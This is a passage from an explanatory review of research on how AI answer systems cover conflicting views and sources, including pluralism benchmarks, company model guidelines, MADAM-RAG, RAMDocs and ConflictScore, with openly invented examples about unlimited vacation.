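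Coverage may also be easier to judge. Agreement between two of the judges was 0.62 out of 1 for coverage and 0.39 for proportion.

WARP normally takes its target from the documents themselves, and people who write reviews are not typical customers. Thakur and colleagues warn that matching a biased collection faithfully can "lend false authority" to it. Planted pages, such as fake reviews, cause a similar problem because they change the target as well as the selection. The researchers suggest using an outside target, such as a survey, where one exists. They tested the method only on reviews and seller forums, with a single scale from negative to positive, which would not fit a dispute with three unrelated positions.

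A balanced set of documents doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised opinions from members of the public on ten policy and technology questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, even though the input included them.

### Measuring coverage with people who hold each view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions about politics and values. Each participant took three questions and, for each, wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

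The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one view. A view counts as represented if its group rates the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, where 4 means "mostly represented". A model's score is the share of views it represents, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

On gun control, for example, they found six views. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the plain version, which applies the coverage rule, and 0.66 on the weighted version, which applies the head-count rule.

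The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. An answer that represented exactly one view per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question has roughly six views and that the models represented a little over two of them. Counting every view that at least one of the eight models represented raises the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48. Representing only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and DeepSeek V3 was the one model that scored higher.

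These scores may understate what the answers contained. People can find their position in an answer and still feel unrepresented, perhaps because it appears next to an objection. The researchers also note that ratings in large groups may vary more, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had no instruction to cover several views, so a better prompt might raise the scores considerably.

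A model that seems neutral can also represent fewer views. On 15 political questions, the models that represented more views tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more slanted. The correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, which could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer may offend nobody while leaving out most people's views.

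A user's own opinion can narrow the answer too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the separate claims people made in real discussions and found that the models covered fewer views when the user had revealed a belief.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when answering factual questions. On most moral questions, it should give context and a range of perspectives without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should make the best case for each and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential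 support".

That phrase combines two rules that can conflict. In the vacation case, "more days" has 80% of the acceptance and a third of the evidence, and the document doesn't explain how to combine them. Its examples don't show how either, since the approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives both sides equal room, at three sentences each. The document does rule out false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, so the model should just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

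OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for slanted questions. On 29 October, the company reorganised the guidance around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 version is therefore probably still a fair guide to the company's approach, though perhaps not to its current wording.

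Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. The constitution says this restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly rather than present a false balance.

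OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more than they dispute, but they emphasise different things. OpenAI has a rule for how much attention each view gets. Anthropic has no such rule and concentrates on deciding whether a question is contested. It does ask that Claude be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would recognise, which is close to what Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured. The companies also differ on whether the model has a view to withhold. One of OpenAI's approved replies on affirmative action begins by denying that the model has any opinion, whereas Anthropic lets Claude decline to share an opinion while admitting that it has one.

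These documents describe intentions. The rates of one-sided answers reported earlier show that products can fall well short of them.

### Government requirements

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to government purchases, and it doesn't specify how much room any view should get. It also lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, so a reader who supports those policies could fairly object that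 its definition of neutrality favours one side.

By contrast, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". On some political questions, a system that covered every view would break the law.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

Each of these approaches depends on someone's judgement about which views, sources or studies count. Critics can correctly object that a company claiming to show "all reasonable views" has only moved its bias into deciding which views are "reasonable". But that judgement matters more under some approaches than others.

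Suppose the search in the vacation case also finds a 21st page, which claims that companies invent all their figures on days off. If the system accepts this as a view, equal room gives it a quarter of the answer. The share of pages gives it about 5%, and the share of strong studies gives it nothing. The coverage rule includes the claim only if it is reasonable, but a misjudgment would affect the answer less, because one sentence would be enough to cover it. The evidence rule depends instead on which studies count as strong. If a reviewer decides that one of the two unfavourable studies is not strong, the split changes from 33–67 to 50–50, while the results of the other three rules stay the same.

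Poole-Dayan and colleagues borrow a definition of the Overton window under which an answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The second test makes sense for questions of value but would admit any popular mistake on questions of fact. A designer could apply the evidence test to facts and the population test to values, though many disputes involve both, and someone would have to separate them.

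Surveying the public doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because someone has to choose which public to survey. The views in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study come from Americans, and the researchers caution that the range would differ elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers that met their criteria for testing coverage against real people's views, and none that did so separately for countries or smaller groups. They also warn that a long list of views proves little unless real people support them.

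OpenAI is wary of making such judgements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's idea of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A similar worry applies to choosing which views to include. When OpenAI compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model applying the Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in a few areas, including political content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In those areas, people disagree about which views deserve a hearing at all, so if a company publishes its test for including a view, readers can at least see why one is missing.

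## Writing the answer and checking that no view was dropped

A system can still produce a one-sided answer after retrieving good pages for every view and deciding how much room each should get, because the model that writes the answer may ignore some of the pages. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly gave a single answer when their input contained contradictory information. Most of the models ignored information in Russian more often than chance would explain, and several favoured information in the language of the question.

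### Why small groups disappear

The plain procedure puts all the documents into one text, and a view that appears there more often is more likely to be included in the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each had two correct answers. They always supplied one document for the first answer and one to three for the second, and none of the documents was false or irrelevant. As the second answer gained documents, the plain procedure's accuracy fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model left out the first answer more often.

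Repeating an argument can give it more weight even when the repetition adds no evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a study called GroupQA, in which paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support. A system that counts copies as one source when it groups documents should therefore also remove the extra copies before the model writes the answer. Otherwise, five versions of a press release will all remain in the model's input.

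According to *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), a document's position in the input also affects how accurately models cite it. A view supported by a single page depends on where that page appears, whereas a view supported by four pages is likely to have at least one in a good position.

### How MADAM-RAG works

MADAM-RAG avoids this competition by having the model read each document separately. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in the paper that supplied the Michael Jordan example. The procedure has five steps:

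1. The system starts a separate copy of the model for each document. Each copy receives only the question and its own document, and writes an answer.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each reader receives the combined answer and explanation, compares them with its own document, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The aggregator combines the revised answers.
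5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until no reader changes its answer, up to a limit of three rounds in total. The user gets the aggregator's last answer.

In the Jordan example, the reader with the only page on the professor answers 1956, however many pages there are about the basketball player. The aggregator can then keep both 1963 and 1956 because they belong to different men. The reader with the false page answers 1998 for the basketball player, but the aggregator rejects 1998 because another page gives 1963 for the same man.

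An honest dispute looks much like that last conflict. A page that says unlimited vacation harms employees contradicts a page that says it helps them, just as an answer of 1998 contradicts an answer of 1963. The procedure has no separate step for telling a dispute from an error, so the outcome depends on the aggregator's judgement.

The method also takes a lot of compute. With ten documents, each round takes ten readers and one aggregator, so three rounds need 33 model calls instead of one. Even if no reader ever changes its answer, the system has to run a second round to detect this, for a total of 22 calls.

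### The RAMDocs test

Wang and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that combines ambiguity, uneven support and planted errors. The questions come from AmbigDocs, an earlier collection about different people or things with the same name. Each question has one to three valid answers (2.2 on average), and each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, they also added up to two documents with the correct answer replaced by a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant documents. The average question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

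A reply is scored as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted ones. If a system had a 70% chance of including each valid answer, independently of the others, it would include both answers to a question with two valid answers only 49% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't mean that most replies gave a single answer.

The next table compares the plain procedure with MADAM-RAG on RAMDocs, AmbigDocs and part of FaithEval. AmbigDocs requires every valid answer. Each question in the part of FaithEval used here has one correct answer, which some of the documents contradict.

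| Model | AmbigDocs: plain → MADAM-RAG | FaithEval: plain → MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs: plain → MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.2% → 58.2% | 27.3% → 43.1% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2% → 52.7% | 38.5% → 57.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% → 63.0% | 21.0% → 38.5% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The paper's summary gives a gain of up to 11.4 percentage points on AmbigDocs with Llama. That figure compares MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG, which selects the most reliable group of documents and did worse on this test than the plain procedure. The gain over the plain procedure was 4.0 points. The gains on FaithEval were much larger, at 15.8 to 19.2 points, so MADAM-RAG's clearest strength is rejecting planted errors.

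On RAMDocs, the best score without MADAM-RAG was 32.6%, and MADAM-RAG raised it by less than two points. But MADAM-RAG lost less accuracy than the other methods as support became more uneven. When the researchers instead added up to three false documents to questions with two correct answers, the plain procedure and Astute RAG each lost 46%. MADAM-RAG declined too but still scored highest.

The later rounds may work against small groups. With the aggregator in place, additional rounds on RAMDocs slightly raised the share of the system's answers that were correct, but slightly lowered the share of correct answers that it gave. Wang and colleagues consider this a good trade because including a false answer can do more harm than omitting a true one. For a system that tries to keep every well-supported view, the loss of correct answers is a reason to stop after one round. Stopping then would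 also reduce the number of calls for ten documents from 33 to 11.

None of the three sets contains disputes between informed sources. They test whether a system can distinguish between two men called Michael Jordan and reject a false birth year, but answering a question about unlimited vacation requires more than that.

### Later results and cheaper methods

*EG-RAG* (Hong, Moon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rounds of discussion with a graph of sentences. The system picks the sentences most relevant to the question, including at least one from every document. A small classifier labels each pair of sentences as supporting, contradicting or neutral. The system groups the sentences by these labels and puts the groups into a single prompt, which the model uses to write the answer.

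On RAMDocs, EG-RAG came close to MADAM-RAG but did not beat it. The scores were 28.2% and 32.4% with GPT-4o-mini, 31.1% and 32.6% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 24.0% and 25.4% with the small model Ministral-8B. EG-RAG won on FaithEval with all three models. (Hong and colleagues measured 32.4% for MADAM-RAG with GPT-4o-mini, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 28.0%, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little.)

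The graph can also label compatible sentences as contradictory. In an example from Hong and colleagues, one sentence says that astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, and another says it had long been known as the ninth planet. The example labels these contradictory, although both are true. EG-RAG's prompt then guides the model to suppress contradictions, which would be the wrong instruction when well-supported sources disagree.

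Much of the benefit may come from answering from each document separately. *To Isolate or to Score?* tested small models on a set with conflicting documents. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.9% to 50.6% when it answered from individual documents chosen at random and took a vote. Scoring the documents first roughly quadrupled the number of calls and did not improve that model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 60.8% when it read all the documents together, and reading them separately lowered this to 58.6%. The vote selects one answer, so this method would need a different final step to keep several views. A system that already groups documents by their separate answers could reuse those answers without extra calls.

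Additional checking also seems to add little. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo et al., November 2026) compared ways of choosing which documents the model reads. Rating each document once for relevance gave a small but reliable improvement. Repeated ratings, additional assessors and votes over several answers brought no reliable further gain. The five open models tested, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, scored between 14% and 23% on RAMDocs. For Mistral-7B, an instruction to give every supported answer added one to three points, a modest gain that takes no extra work.

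Separate reading works only if the model extracts the right answer from each document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) used a small model to extract an answer from each Chinese or English document, then applied fixed rules to group the answers and report every group. The system scored 97% when the documents contained phrases such as "the answer is". Without those phrases, it scored 30%, while the same model reading all the documents in one prompt scored at least 65%. With perfect extraction, the system scored 100% on both versions of the documents, so the errors came from extraction.

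Another option is to train a model on conflicting documents. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for correct answers when documents conflicted with each other or with the model's memory, and gave extra practice on whichever kind of conflict was providing the weaker training signal. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the F1 score on RAMDocs from 53.3 with standard training to 58.7. (F1 gives partial credit, so these figures aren't comparable with the percentages above.) Most of the gain came from conflicts with memory, where the score rose from 49.2 to 58.0, compared with a rise from 57.2 to 59.2 for conflicts between documents. Each training question had only one target answer, so the reward did not encourage the model to report two.

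Several of these projects treat disagreement as something to remove. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) found that models discarded too much evidence from RAMDocs when asked directly to judge conflicting passages. Its method locates conflicts step by step and keeps more evidence, but still aims to delete contradictory claims. *Architecture Matters* tested a modified version of MADAM-RAG that detected contradictions well but resolved them poorly. One remedy it suggests is giving more weight to readers who agree with the majority, which would bring back the majority assumption.

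### Merging positions before writing

A system can also decide what the answer will report before the model writes any of it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (January 2026) did this for film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing. A formula merges these records into one verdict per aspect. Another model turns the verdicts into short statements and then into a paragraph, without weighing the reviews itself.

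The researchers compared this with prompting the model to combine all the reviews directly. GPT-4.1 rated each summary from 1 to 10 on how clearly it showed disagreement between critics.

| Model | Writes from all the reviews | Writes from merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

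Merging first greatly improved the results of the two weakest models and made little difference to the Qwen models, but GPT-5 did worse with it. This may be because the formula chooses the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the reviews overall. Suppose seven critics like a film's pacing and three dislike it. A favourable verdict disagrees with three reviews and an unfavourable one with seven, so the formula chooses the favourable verdict. If the formula simply adds up the disagreements and treats each aspect separately, it amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. Only a tie would then produce a mixed verdict. The summary could still contrast good acting with a bad script, but it would leave out the three critics' dislike of the pacing, which a capable model that reads the reviews itself can mention.

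An answer system could keep the separation but skip the merging. It would first list each view with its supporting documents, its main reason and the strength of its evidence, and the model would then turn the list into prose. This seems promising because comparing the answer with the list would make a missing view easy to spot. However, Aghaebe and colleagues tested only film reviews and always merged.

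### Three layouts for an answer

The right layout depends on why the sources disagree. In Cattan and colleagues' tests, having the model first name the type of conflict improved its replies to contested questions. This step would also help the model choose a layout. The three example answers below are about unlimited vacation, and all the evidence in them is invented.

**Conditional on the reading.** This layout suits a question whose answer changes with its meaning, when the sources agree about each meaning. If someone asks whether unlimited vacation benefits employees, the system could write:

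> It depends on what you mean by a benefit. All three surveys that measured job satisfaction found that employees are somewhat more satisfied. But they usually lose money when they leave, because they have no unused days for the company to pay out.

Each sentence states which meaning of the question it answers, so readers can find the one they had in mind. This layout would mislead readers if the surveys disagreed about satisfaction, because saying "it depends" would hide a dispute about the evidence.

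**Attributed views with reasons.** When the evidence is closely balanced, the answer should say who found what and why they think so. Suppose the user asks whether employees take more days off, and the only good evidence is two studies of similar quality:

> Researchers disagree. A study of 40 companies found that employees took about two more days off a year, which it attributes to nobody running out of allowance. A study of 35 companies found that they took about two fewer, and suggests that people hesitate to take time off when they don't know how much is normal. Neither study is clearly better.

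The reasons let readers judge which explanation fits their own workplace. They have to come from the documents, like the choices in a clarifying question. The layout also suits disputes about values, where the reasons matter more than the number of people on each side.

**A leading view with its main dissent.** When the evidence favours one view but hasn't settled the matter, the answer should start with that view. Suppose there are three good studies, as in the example used earlier for dividing up the room:

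> Probably not. Two of the three good studies found that employees took fewer days off, and the third found that they took more. One writer suggests that the result depends on whether the company requires a minimum number of days, but none of the studies tested this.

Someone who reads only the first two words still gets the likelier answer, and can see from "probably" that it isn't certain. If the only source that disagreed were discredited, giving its view even this much space would create false balance.

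When a question is both ambiguous and contested, the answer can deal with each meaning in turn and use the second or third layout for any meaning on which the sources disagree.

### Stating the strength of support

Writers should count independent studies, not web pages. If most of the pages repeat a single study, writing "most sources say" misleads readers about the strength of the evidence.

The answer should also make clear that it covers only the evidence the system found. A system that has read ten pages can report that two of the three studies it found support one view, but it has no basis for writing "most research shows" unless one of those pages is a review of the research. Including the date of the newest study also helps readers tell whether the answer might be out of date.

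The wording should treat the sides alike unless the evidence differs. Writing "studies show" for one view and "critics claim" for the other can favor the first view even if both get equal space. Where the evidence does differ, the writer should say so next to the weaker view, as in "one small study found the opposite". "Some experts disagree" is less useful, because readers can't tell whether "some" means one person or half the field.

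### ConflictScore

Once the model has written an answer, the system can check it against the documents. Many checks accept a statement if any document supports it. The sentence "unlimited vacation benefits employees" would pass even if half the documents contradicted it.

ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, looks for such conflicts in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims.
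2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. The system calculates two scores. The count score is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and one contradicting document. For the ratio score, it divides the number of contradicting documents for each claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results.

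Lower scores are better. For an example, take the earlier set of ten documents in which four say unlimited vacation benefits employees, four say it doesn't, and two only explain how such policies work. Suppose the model writes an answer with these three claims:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sets no fixed number of days | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |
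| The policy benefits employees | 4 | 4 | Yes | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| It makes employees more satisfied | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Two of the three claims have conflicting evidence, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is (0 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.25. If the model rewrites the second claim as "sources disagree about whether the policy benefits employees", all eight documents support at least part of it and the conflict disappears. Rewriting the third claim in a similar way would also remove its conflict and bring both scores to zero.

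To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench, which contains 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted for 93.5% of the claims. It detected 90% of the real conflicts and reported a conflict in only 2% of the cases without one. False alarms were more common for claims from Wan and colleagues' disputed questions. When the documents on these claims did not conflict, Gemini reported a conflict 16% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 29% of the time.

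### Asking for balance and feeding conflicts back

Asking a model to be balanced barely changed its scores. Liu and colleagues took 100 disputed questions with conflicting documents and had three models write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each. GPT-5.4-mini had a count score of 0.513 when the prompt didn't mention conflict, 0.504 when it asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and 0.502 when it gave detailed rules. Qwen3-32B scored 0.539 with no mention of conflict, 0.520 with the short request, and 0.558 with the detailed rules.

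Telling the model about specific conflicts worked better. The test used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, with two options per question. Each model answered using ten search results, ran ConflictScore on its own answer, and then answered again, given the conflicts it had found. A control prompt asked for answers that took account of the evidence but did not use ConflictScore.

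| Model | Accuracy of ordinary answers | Gain from control prompt (points) | Gain from conflict feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Gemini's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.96%, but the control prompt alone produced almost half of that gain. ConflictScore found a conflict in Gemini's first answer to 221 questions. On these questions, the feedback corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers and made 5 of the 171 right answers wrong. Across the four models, it made between 1.6% and 3.9% of the right answers wrong in such cases.

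In one of these failures, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but then changed its answer because several official-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too. TruthfulQA also has one right answer per question, so the results show that conflict feedback can make answers more accurate, but not that it makes them include more views.

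### What the scores miss

ConflictScore treats all documents alike, so a conspiracy website can create a conflict with a medical review. Liu and colleagues tried having the model judge the documents' trustworthiness first, but this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

The score can also penalise an answer that attributes both views properly. Suppose the rewritten vacation answer says that four sources find a benefit and four do not, and that three report higher satisfaction and one does not. If the model splits each of these sentences in two, it may label the documents on the other side as contradicting each half. Four of the five claims would then have a conflict. Compared with the one-sided answer, the count score would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and the ratio score from 0.25 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues suspect that this kind of splitting explains why detailed instructions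 didn't help more. The reports may have become more balanced without scoring better.

Another problem is that the ratio score favours the majority. If 16 documents support "employees take more days off" and three contradict it, the claim has a ratio of 3/19, or 0.16, and the opposite claim has a ratio of 0.84. An answer that states only the majority view therefore scores much better than one that states only the minority view, although both leave out a side.

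The most important gap in ConflictScore is that it checks only what the answer includes. If the vacation answer says only that the company sets no fixed number of days, it leaves out every view but still gets a perfect score of zero on both measures. A second check should therefore start from the groups of documents. For each group, a model looks for a sentence in the answer that reports the group's view, and checks that the answer doesn't overstate or understate the support for that view. This takes one comparison per group. Nobody seems to have tested the check in this form, and the model will sometimes miss a view that is in the answer, as it does when it looks for a view in a retrieved passage.

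ConflictScore itself needs many more comparisons. An answer with 20 claims and ten documents requires 200 labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost ten seconds per item on ConflictBench. That delay is acceptable for testing but too long for most live searches, where a system could instead check only the two or three most important claims.

### A short test routine

Designers can also test the whole system by changing its input and checking how the answer changes. They should first run the same input several times, because many systems' answers vary slightly between runs. For each answer, they record which views it contains and which one it presents as the strongest, ignoring differences in wording.

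1. **Reverse the order of the documents.** The views and their stated strength should stay the same. Test sets can hide this weakness. Lee and colleagues found that RAMDocs puts a document with a correct answer first for 476 of its 500 questions. Shuffling the documents lowered the accuracy of their unfiltered method by 1.4 points on average.
2. **Remove one group of documents.** This time the answer should change, because one view has lost its support. If it stays the same, either the view was already missing or the model is writing it from memory. The designers should repeat this for each group, since removing the largest group may reveal a view that never appeared before.
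3. **Reword the question.** "Is unlimited vacation good for employees?" and "Is unlimited vacation bad for employees?" should produce the same views with the same stated strength, even if one answer begins with yes and the other with no. The designers should try this first with the same documents and then with a new search. If the views change only after the new search, the fault lies in retrieval and not in the writing.

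For a question with two groups and two rewordings, the routine requires seven answers in addition to the repeated first run: one for the reversed order, two for the removals and four for the rewordings.
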